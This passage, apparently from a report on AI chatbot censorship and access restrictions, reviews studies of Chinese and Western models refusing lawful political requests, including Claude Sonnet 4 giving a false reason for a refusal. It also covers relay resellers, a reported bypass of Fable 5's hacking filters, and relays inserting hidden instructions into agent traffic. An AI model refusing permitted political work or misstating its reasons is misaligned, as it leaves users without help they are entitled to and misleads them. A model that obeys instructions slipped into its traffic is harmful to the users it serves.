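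DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat could also stop after searching the web but before answering. Of the questions that weren't stopped at the input, DeepSeek answered 88% when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. This may be because search results contain forbidden facts that then appear in the answer, but DeepSeek may also have searched more often on the most sensitive subjects.

A chatbot sends its answer in pieces, so much of the text may arrive before the output filter reacts. When asked who leads China, Qwen sent the researchers' machine a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed a connection problem and a warning about inappropriate content. The blocked answers that Qwen and DeepSeek sent were on average nearly as long as normal ones. Services that blocked an answer after a search had already sent the links they found, and Kimi sent an average of 27 per question.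 Some links led to Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which the Great Firewall blocks.

Few users can decrypt their own traffic, so this leak hardly helps them get information. But it sometimes reveals the censorship, because an answer appears on the screen briefly and then vanishes. Doubao's blocks are harder to recognise because it can stop partway through a reply and add a polite sentence saying it cannot answer, which looks like part of an ordinary response. However, a small pop-up also suggests changing the subject.

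The filters also produce records. Doubao attaches a risk number to its messages, and Qwen labelled questions it had not blocked with tags such as "Politics" and "Censorship". Every service except DeepSeek contacted servers in China during the chats. Police who obtained such records could search them for people who had asked about a subject, even if the chatbot had told those people nothing.

Ablove and colleagues ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 to find out whether the filters differ by country. The services blocked in the same way in all three places, and four of them stopped the same questions at the input stage. A user in Taipei was therefore subject to Chinese censorship but not to Chinese law. The team did not test from mainland China, where the companies could apply stricter filters.

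### Help with a petition, but not in China

The models also refuse requests themselves, with or without a filter. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

| Share of requests refused (English) | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
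|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could help people organise. One reason is that rulers can learn about local problems from complaints, while organised crowds threaten them. The Chinese models also treated organising as more sensitive than opinion, even when both favoured the government. They refused 54% of requests to help mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support for it. But they refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government, so they were less tolerant of criticism than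 the social media censors appear to have been.

When asked in Chinese, the same models more often evaded political requests without refusing them. They gave vague advice, heavy qualifications or referrals to official channels in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English. A count of refusals would miss these answers. Even with evasive answers included, the models treated requests about China and other countries more alike in Chinese than in English, so they may really have been somewhat less strict in Chinese. The Chinese results are based on preliminary coding by AI reviewers.

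Filters and models need separate tests, as Doubao's results show. Doubao had by far the fewest filter blocks of the five services. But when Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models only to classify requests by how far they involved organising people, Doubao was the only one that refused any. Every request it refused to classify concerned organising political activity in China.

### Western models and restrictive governments

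The American models' 22.9% refusal rate for China suggests that the problem extends beyond companies under Chinese law. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined the problem across more countries. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and a trust that Meta funded pays for its work. The ten models it tested included Meta's own and models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

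In March 2026, the Board asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about national authorities in ten places. Five of them actively punish criticism of those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the Board named four targets, such as the leader and the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. It wrote in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the cloud companies' additional filters.

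The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive governments and 14% of those about permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The sample covered only ten places, so the plausible range is wide, from about 2.8 to 27. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of those about restrictive governments and 16% of the others.

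The reasons the models gave were often false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it didn't make such material about "any political figure, regardless of country". It then produced every flyer the Board requested about Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer about Thailand's king, citing lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, although the request came from Australia.

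Caution can be reasonable, since a protest flyer could send someone in Bangkok to prison, but the models could have written the flyer and warned the user about the law. Refusing doesn't make a Thai exile in Brisbane any safer, and a dissident in Bangkok may already have decided to take the risk.

The Board also asked models for opinions. They declined to give one 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive governments. When they did answer, they were more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% for permissive governments. These answers treated the danger of protesting as a lack of good reasons to protest, which is a different claim and one that suits the government.

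These results describe the models that other companies build products on, not the finished chatbots, which have their own instructions and filters. The Board warns that models change often and that it used few prompts. But Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern for China when they tested mostly newer American models with different requests.

### The same question in another script

Chinese is particularly useful for testing whether a model's answers depend on the language of the question, because the same sentence can be written in two scripts without changing the wording. People in mainland China mainly use Simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones, so much more of the Simplified text online has passed through Chinese censorship.

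*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) tested seven Western models with prompts in Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters. The prompts asked the models to "tell me about" 582 censored terms, 500 people detained in China, 65 other sensitive subjects and, for comparison, 491 random nouns. Asked in Simplified characters about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, ChatGPT described their music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. Asked in Traditional characters, it described mass detention and accused the government of genocide.

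Other results were less consistent. The researchers built a classifier to judge whether an answer resembled text from Baidu's censored encyclopedia or from Chinese Wikipedia. Answers in Simplified characters resembled censored text significantly more often for GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. For Llama, however, the random nouns also produced a significant difference, which censorship is unlikely to explain. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, and the classifier judged almost none of their Simplified answers censored.

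The seven models, however, refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified ones (7,850 times). Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for most of the difference. Anyone who measured censorship by refusals alone would have concluded that the models censored less in Simplified characters, the script used in mainland China.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *State media control influences large language models* that training text can cause such a bias. They searched a public collection of training data for passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of the Chinese documents matched, as did up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material in the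 training data.

The team then gave Llama 2, a small open-weight model, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on similar subjects had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, but the one trained on scripted news answered no and called China a "people's democracy".

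The experiment shows how state media can affect a small model that had been trained on little Chinese text, but not how much of a commercial chatbot's bias comes from the same cause. Across 37 countries with their own dominant languages, commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is consistent with state media being the cause, but other differences between the countries could also explain the pattern. Newer models may have absorbed even more state media. Messing, who co-wrote the study, reports that they complete phrases from Chinese state media more often than the models in the original study did.

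### Orders, caution or training text

A slanted answer may come from a government order, a company's caution or the text the model learned from. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains that these causes are hard to separate because a developer's home region affects its training text, the languages it supports and the legal limits it must respect, all at once.

For Chinese chatbots, the law is clearly part of the explanation. *State censorship shapes how Chinese chatbots respond to sensitive political topics* reports that switching between Chinese and English changed the answers much less than switching between Chinese and foreign models. If training text were the main cause, the language should have mattered more. But all five companies that Ablove and colleagues tested work under the same rules, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao.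 The companies evidently have room to decide how much to block.

Caution could explain why the Chinese models refuse ordinary criticism, since a company may lose its licence over one forbidden answer but suffers little from an unnecessary refusal. When three of the models only had to classify requests, they could tell criticism from organising, and correctly recognised 95% of the critical requests as not mobilising anyone. But Liu and colleagues cannot rule out that the models learned to avoid sensitive subjects from general safety training or from censored text.

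Laws and government orders do not seem to explain all of the Western models' refusals. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five flyers about Cambodia's king, though Cambodia has little power to give Meta orders about a model tested from Australia. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, higher than any other permissive one. Restrictive laws cannot explain Taiwan's rate, but caution about any subject that looks politically sensitive could. The Board says it cannot determine the causes.

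Researchers could narrow the possibilities by changing one thing at a time:

| Put the same questions to | A difference would point to |
|---|---|
| A hosted chatbot and a downloaded copy of the same model | Filters or system instructions |
| A model before and after its later training | The developer's choices in that training |
| Two copies, one trained without state media | Training text |
| One chatbot, from accounts in two countries | A country-specific version |
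| One chatbot, before and after a government demand | An order, if the company changed nothing else |

None of these tests can show for certain whether a company changed its answers because a government ordered it to or because it was being cautious, since it can use the same filter in either case. Only direct evidence can settle the question, such as a written demand, internal instructions or testimony from employees.

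### Requests from governments and versions for one country

Turkey acted openly against a chatbot in July 2025, when a court in Ankara ordered a block on some posts by Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X, after its replies insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Grok's maker, xAI, was also facing an outcry elsewhere over antisemitic replies, and said it was removing inappropriate posts.

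The court could do this because each of Grok's replies was a public post with its own address. Private chats have no such address, so to keep ChatGPT from insulting a president, a government would have to block the whole service or get OpenAI to change it.

To satisfy one government without affecting users elsewhere, a provider can make a separate version for that country. It could use the same model everywhere and add an instruction or filter only for accounts there. Social media companies already hide posts in a single country, much as Zoom's tool excludes participants by country. Outsiders are less likely to notice this kind of censorship. For example, the Oversight Board's tests from Australia could not have detected a special version for Saudi Arabia.

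Answers can also vary by language without any known government request. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study by Urman and Makhortykh of how chatbots answered questions about Russia's government. In Russian, Google's chatbot followed Russian censorship more closely than in English or Ukrainian, and it tended to spread false information about Vladimir Putin's opponents. Russian training text could cause this even without a government order or a special version of the chatbot.

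### Silent omission

Google's censored Chinese search engine showed users a notice when it left out results, so they knew to look elsewhere, even though they didn't learn what had been removed. A chatbot can leave a massacre out of a well-organised history of the year it happened, and users may not notice that anything is missing.

Refusal rates need to be paired with detectability, the share of altered answers that users can recognise as altered. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions about a crackdown. One openly refuses 40, while the other refuses five and leaves important facts out of 25 more without saying so. The second chatbot alters fewer answers, but its users may notice only the five refusals.

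| | Open chatbot | Silent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusals | 40 | 5 |
| Answers with hidden omissions | 0 | 25 |
| Total altered | 40 | 30 |
| Detectability | 100% | 17% |

The silent chatbot looks eight times better if we count only refusals, and it does give more complete answers, but its users will also believe 25 misleading ones. For someone deciding whether it is safe to attend a demonstration, a plain refusal may be less dangerous than an answer that omits last week's arrests.

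Researchers can count omissions by listing the facts a complete answer should contain and checking which are missing. Users can check roughly by asking the same question in another language or asking a model from another country, although both models may have learned from the same censored text. Outsiders once measured censorship on social media by counting deleted posts, but a chatbot's answer is usually visible only to the person who asked.

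The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. A company can do this for filters and system instructions because it knows when it applies them. It should not leave the explanation to the model, which may cite a rule that does not exist, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. Bias from training text is harder to disclose because nothing is removed when the model answers, and the company may not know what is missing.

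## AI companies' country exclusions and the resellers who get around them

AI providers also refuse to serve whole countries, whether or not the governments there object to them. Hong Kong lies outside the Great Firewall, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots to people in the city. To a user, such an exclusion can look just like a state's block. Disguised traffic can get through a state's border filter, but it may not get a user past a provider, which can check phone numbers, payment cards and passports as well as IP addresses.

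### Four places, two kinds of refusal

Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, which lists the places where the company offers its chatbot, omits China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran. OpenAI's list for ChatGPT omits them too. Google offers Gemini in nearly 240 countries and territories but not to ordinary users in these four, according to Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026).

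| Place | The state's own block | Do the three providers serve it? | Who would have to relent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | ChatGPT and Gemini fail; Claude's site answered in April 2026 | No | Both sides for ChatGPT and Gemini; perhaps only Anthropic for Claude |
| Hong Kong | None known | No | The providers |
| Russia | No clear block outside mobile shutdowns | No | The providers |
| Iran | Changes often; ChatGPT was reachable in late January 2026 | No | Usually both sides |

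Official bans do not reliably show where people can use a chatbot. Surfshark counted 14 government bans on ChatGPT, Grok or DeepSeek in 13 countries, many of them democracies. Italy blocked ChatGPT for almost a month in 2023 over data protection and later banned DeepSeek. Ranking countries by such bans would make Italy look stricter than Russia, where the leading American providers had never offered their chatbots.

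People may have to work out for themselves that an AI company excludes their country. OpenAI lists the places it serves but not those it refuses, so the only sign of exclusion is a place's absence from the list. GreatFire found in February 2026 that people in mainland China could open ChatGPT's list, although the firewall blocks ChatGPT itself.

### What the April 2026 tests can show

Voidly found that Claude's site is reachable in China while ChatGPT and Gemini are not, but this rests on only 12 to 14 tests of each service over two weeks in April 2026. The tests came from OONI, a project whose volunteers run software that checks whether websites load. If the firewall disrupted 19% of connections to Claude, 14 tests in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty. The tests may also have come from only a few ISPs. The results make a complete block of Claude during those two weeks very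 unlikely, but they cannot rule out partial or local blocking.

Voidly suggests that ISP filters caused the few abnormal results from Russia. The evidence is weak, because a few failed tests are normal on any network and Voidly's table gives the same "interference" label to all five tested sites in the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada and Spain.

Such tests only check whether a site responds, so Claude passes in China even though nobody there can openly sign up. Voidly acknowledges this but still advises businesses to call Claude from China, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

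### From a loose rule to ownership checks

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese developers could build products on its models through its developer interface, or API, until the company closed this route in July 2024. GZERO Media reported that OpenAI gave no specific reason and that neither government had forced it to act.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its country exclusions to cover ownership as well as location. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled by companies from an excluded place, wherever it operates. A stake of more than 50% counts as control. A Singapore company with a Chinese majority owner therefore lost access, although Anthropic serves Singapore. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI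 had done so a year earlier, without the ownership rule.

Exclusions also affect products built on the models. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, limits its AI assistant to certain places because its model suppliers require it to.

Anthropic began photo ID and selfie checks in April 2026. *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* (Osawa) reports that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, within about a week, though he did not know whether the new check was the cause. According to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026), Anthropic stepped up its detection that summer after reports that two large companies, Ant Group and ByteDance, had used overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs to reach Claude.

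By September the wave of account closures had reached people in China who got Claude through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, according to 雷峰网's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*. The article reports that one account registered in Singapore was linked to China because it was in use on a Sunday that was a working day in China, to make up for the Mid-Autumn holiday, but not in Singapore.

### Account closures in October 2026

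In early October, users in Hong Kong began to report that Anthropic had closed their accounts without warning. Jin's *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (2026) describes one who had used Claude through a commercial VPN for about six months before receiving an email that mentioned suspicious signals. Черкесова's *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* reports that a foreign IP address and a foreign payment card were not enough to prevent a closure. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026) warned Russians that they could be next, and Jin had already found one Russian case, a manager at Yandex.

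Later that month, people who lived outside the excluded countries also complained. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen with a four-year visa for New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He said Anthropic closed his account as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Russians in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. Another user could still export his old chats but could not send new questions, and his appeal failed.

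Anthropic's published policy contains no rule about nationality, and the company did not comment on the complaints. A new version that took effect on 12 November again refers to users' location and company ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. A blanket ban on Chinese passports is unlikely, because some holders passed the check and kept their accounts, though others passed and later lost theirs. The Russian reports are more uniform but few, and people whose passports caused no trouble had little reason to post. Anthropic may have weighed the passport together with other signs, such as an earlier login from Russia.

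Anthropic has not published how many of these closures concerned location. 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, reports that Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts for all reasons in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 closures, or about one for every nine appeals. This ratio does not measure how often Anthropic closed accounts by mistake, because many closed accounts probably belonged to spammers who never appealed, and some innocent users may have given up. One Chinese user had spent months preparing to be found out, but lost the account because Anthropic's system judged the owner to be under 18.

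### Sanctions, security and copying

Anthropic attributes its exclusions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks". American sanctions are a plausible reason in Iran, where they also led Google to refuse Signal's disguised traffic, but they explain Hong Kong less well. Sanctions also can't explain why OpenAI serves Afghanistan, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Myanmar, Nicaragua and Sudan while Anthropic serves none of them, since both are American companies under the same law. The exclusions are evidently partly the company's own choice. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) states that the US government bars people in China from Claude and ChatGPT, but OpenAI and Anthropic enforce these exclusions through their own terms of service. A US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (Fortune, 2026) is separate from these exclusions.

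The security argument concerns companies more than individuals. Anthropic points out that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. That is a good reason to keep a powerful model away from a state-controlled company, but it applies much less to a student in Guangzhou or a lawyer in Hong Kong.

AI companies also have reason to suspect individual accounts because customers can use them to copy a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused entities linked to Alibaba of a similar campaign, according to The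 News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic private user might reach in a few months. A provider therefore can't easily tell these accounts from genuine customers by volume alone. Providers may be tempted to judge accounts by location, payment and identity instead, but those checks also catch people who have copied nothing.

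Enforcement costs Anthropic money, which suggests that it takes these reasons seriously. Its prospectus attributes 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers it later found had broken its rules, which 袁 puts at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. These figures cover every kind of breach, so the share from excluded countries is unknown.

Critics doubt that country exclusions stop the people they target. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that restrictions can miss determined actors while harming legitimate developers and researchers. A laboratory that wants to copy Claude can replace a thousand closed accounts. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* at least partly supports the critics, describing increasingly sophisticated workarounds among start-ups and researchers. But exclusions that some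 people evade can still make copying slower and more expensive, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much copying they have prevented.

### What exclusion costs a dissident

A dissident in an excluded country has to get past the state's filter and then hide their location from the AI company. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* says that Claude users must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from a supported location. OpenAI blocks users who pay with a card from outside its supported countries and territories, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Someone with an account from a supported country may have trouble logging in while visiting an excluded one, and sometimes after returning home.

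Country exclusions are especially awkward for exiles. A journalist who fled Russia may live in Tbilisi on a Russian passport, because the only government that could issue another document is the one they fled. If the complaints in Meduza are accurate, the journalist can lose their account because of that passport, even in a country where Claude is available, and may lose the work stored in it at short notice. This could harm a small newsroom in exile more than never having had the service.

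Many excluded users will turn to Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to get. Fortune reported that in June 2026 the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese. Chinese models work well for programming, but they are a poor replacement for a user who needs help with a petition in Shenyang, because they usually refuse such requests about China, as Liu and colleagues found.

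Exclusion has an advantage for dissidents, because the provider has no local staff for the police to threaten and holds fewer conversations from the country. But this is little help to dissidents who still use the model through someone else's account.

### How a relay works

A relay is a server that pools accounts with AI providers and resells access to them. Chinese developers call it a transfer station. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* investigated the market, and a request through a relay typically goes as follows:

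1. The customer pays the relay and receives a key that the relay itself has issued.
2. The customer's software sends each question to the relay with this key.
3. The relay selects one of its own accounts and forwards the question to the provider.
4. The provider answers the relay, which passes the answer back and deducts the cost from the customer's balance.

The provider sees the relay's address and an account that many customers may share. These customers don't need a foreign phone number, a foreign card or a passport, because someone else opened the account. If the provider closes it, the relay can switch to another, possibly without the customers noticing. Anthropic's terms forbid sharing an account or a key, so the arrangement breaches them even where Claude is available.

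Unlike a relay, an airport carries encrypted traffic across the border but leaves customers to get their own AI accounts. Stricter identity checks therefore make relays more attractive than airports. ChinaTalk observes that the photo and selfie check should have made Claude much harder to reach from China, yet people there could still use it through a relay.

### Ten thousand relays, then eighty thousand

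Team Cymru, a security company that analyses internet traffic, searched for relays in the summer of 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the company confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. A longer search finds more servers, so the rise may overstate the market's growth. Most relays run one of two free programs that anyone can install, so some may serve only a few colleagues rather than operate as businesses.

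The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Pressure on one company would therefore remove only a small part of the market. Signal, by contrast, could no longer disguise its traffic after Google and Amazon changed their policies.

Team Cymru also examined a group of 304 relays in the United States. Over eight days, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent them about 14 terabytes and received more than 7. Each address sent an average of up to 440 megabytes per day, far more than a person could type, so either software must have produced most of it or many people must have shared each address.

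Seventeen relays sent 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru considers the volume consistent with automated querying, but it could not read the contents and so could not confirm that anyone was copying a model. Ordinary programming is at least as likely, because most of the data went to the API. Someone copying a model wants its answers, while a programming assistant resends long files and the earlier conversation with every request and may get back only a few changed lines.

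A supply chain has grown up around the relays. One of the two programs has 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sell access through relays, seven that sell proxies that use home internet connections, and two that sell accounts with AI providers. Markovic reports that the account sellers exploit promotional offers and may use stolen credentials.

### Prices and payment

Relays often sell tokens, the units in which providers charge for text, at about 10% of the official price, according to ChinaTalk. Tom's Hardware lists three practices that keep prices this low: using stolen credentials, secretly substituting cheaper models, and selling customers' prompts and answers as training data. Relay software can also turn a flat-rate subscription into API access, so several customers can share an allowance meant for one person.

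A simple calculation shows why the discount should worry a customer. Let *p* be the relay's price for a million tokens, *c* its cost for the genuine model and *s* its cost for a cheap substitute. If the relay sends a share *q* of its traffic to the genuine model, it breaks even when

*p* = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*s*

Suppose a relay charges $1 for usage that officially costs $10. If it pays the official price for the genuine model and $0.10 for a substitute, it can afford to send only about 9% of its traffic to the genuine model. If it instead gets genuine access for $0.80 through shared subscriptions, it can supply what it advertises and still make a profit. A low price therefore means that the relay has cheap accounts, cheats its customers or earns money from their data, but the customer can't tell which.

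Customers pay relays through WeChat Pay or Alipay. Of the 100 relays Chainalysis surveyed, 40 also took cryptocurrency, mainly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency. Cryptocurrency lets customers avoid the Chinese payment services, but it is not anonymous, and Chainalysis was able to trace payments and identify wallets with suspected links to China. Payments from these wallets to relays rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models, which suggests that buyers want the latest models in particular.

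### Whether relays supply the model they advertise

Some relays do not serve the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified the models behind several relays from their answers and found that substitution was widespread among the relays it audited. One relay's "GPT-5" was GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model, and another's "GPT-4o-mini" was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The audit doesn't show how common substitution is among the 80,000 relays that Team Cymru counted.

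Resellers who substitute one model for another can deprive customers of political information as well as money. A customer who pays for GPT-5 to ask about a crackdown may get an answer from a Chinese model trained to avoid the subject, and could conclude that even an American model won't provide information about it. The Chinese chatbots in the earlier tests carried their makers' names, so users at least knew whose model they were using.

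Auditors can test a relay by asking it and the official service the same questions. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the genuine model answers consistently and a cheaper one often answers differently. New questions are easy to generate, so a relay's operator cannot simply prepare for a known test.

Detecting a substituted model is harder if the relay sends only some requests to it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls this mixed routing, and distinguishes it from full substitution, in which every request goes to the substitute. If a relay diverts 10% of requests, an auditor who asks 20 questions has a 12% chance of never reaching the substitute. With 50 questions the chance falls to 0.5%. In practice an auditor needs more questions, because a single answer rarely identifies a model with certainty.

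All of these tests compare the relay with the official service, which the typical relay customer can't access. Someone abroad would have to run them and publish the results, but a relay could change its behaviour the next day. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends official access wherever people can get it, but acknowledges that telling people to avoid relays is not enough where regional restrictions or high prices leave them no alternative.

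### Pressure from providers and from Beijing

Providers look for relays among their own customers. Okta, which sells identity checks, reports that Anthropic developed a system that fingerprinted accounts in Asian time zones, but said it would remove the system because it had other methods. Team Cymru has given the affected providers the addresses of the relays it found. A provider can block those addresses quickly, but an operator can rent another server just as quickly. Closing accounts does more damage, since replacing each one takes the operator money or effort.

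The Chinese government has its own objections to relays. On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and political security, published a warning about them on WeChat. Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that the ministry said some relays kept user data without adequate encryption and others might leak or sell it. The ministry also objected to unauthorised transfers of data out of China, but acknowledged that some operators were legitimate.

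The ministry's warning is accurate about the risks it lists, and independent investigators found the same ones. But it omits the ministry itself, the danger that matters most to a dissident. The ministry's advice to choose authorised platforms would lead users to services that must obey Chinese censorship and security law.

China has tolerated relays so far because its programmers and companies want the best foreign models for their work, much as they once wanted GitHub. A relay that mainly sells programming help serves the economy without making a foreign chatbot easy for the general public to use. That tolerance does little to protect political users, because the police can act against one customer and leave the relay running.

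### What the operator can read

A relay operator can read every question and answer that passes through the server. Unlike a VPN, which only carries the encrypted conversation, a relay has to decrypt each question before forwarding it from another account.

| Who | Direct account through a VPN | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| User's ISP | Sees a connection to the VPN | Sees a connection to the relay |
| VPN or relay operator | Sees which service the user visits, but not the text | Reads the full text and knows the customer's account |
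| AI provider | Reads the text and knows the customer's account | Reads the text but sees only the relay's account |

The relay hides the user from the provider, and so from any government that obtains the provider's records. But for someone in China, this usually replaces a small risk from a provider in California with a larger one, because the relay's operator is unknown and may live within reach of the Chinese police.

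Even an operator who means no harm can endanger customers. According to Markovic, the newer of the two relay programs has a feature for auditing prompts, so even an operator with little skill can review what customers write. Operators who sell conversations as training data have to store them first, and a buyer, a hacker or a police officer could then search the collection for names. Most of it is probably code, so a question about the 1989 massacre or a draft appeal for a detained colleague would be easy to find. An Alipay payment could supply the customer's legal name.

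Relay operators can also change the text they pass on. An operator could add a hidden instruction to a question or remove a paragraph from an answer, and the customer would have no original to compare it with. Using a relay is riskier still with an AI agent that can run commands on the user's computer, because a dishonest operator could insert a command into the reply.

For someone at risk, a relay is therefore suitable only for text they would be willing to show the police, such as a programming problem or a published article that needs translating. Leaving out names offers limited protection, because details such as a workplace, a date and a city can identify a source. A person who needs help with a witness statement is safer if a trusted friend abroad can ask the question through their own account in a country the provider serves, or if no hosted model is used at all.

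## What a provider's own government can switch off

A friend abroad with a legitimate account can lose access to a model too, because the provider must obey its home government. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July.

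### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June with filters that block many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns about the model to senior officials.

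On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before releasing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Russian journalist in Tbilisi, one in New York on a temporary visa, and some of Anthropic's own staff.

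Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to inform a single company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

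The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that revealed a few minor flaws, all already known. The company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

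Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company has an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its position in an open letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's AI testing centre makes such assessments. By Anthropic's account, researchers from that centre found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong.

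### Why everyone lost the models

The order depended on users' nationality, which a hosted service has little reason to record. The usual checks on IP addresses, phone numbers and payment cards do not show which passport a user holds. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

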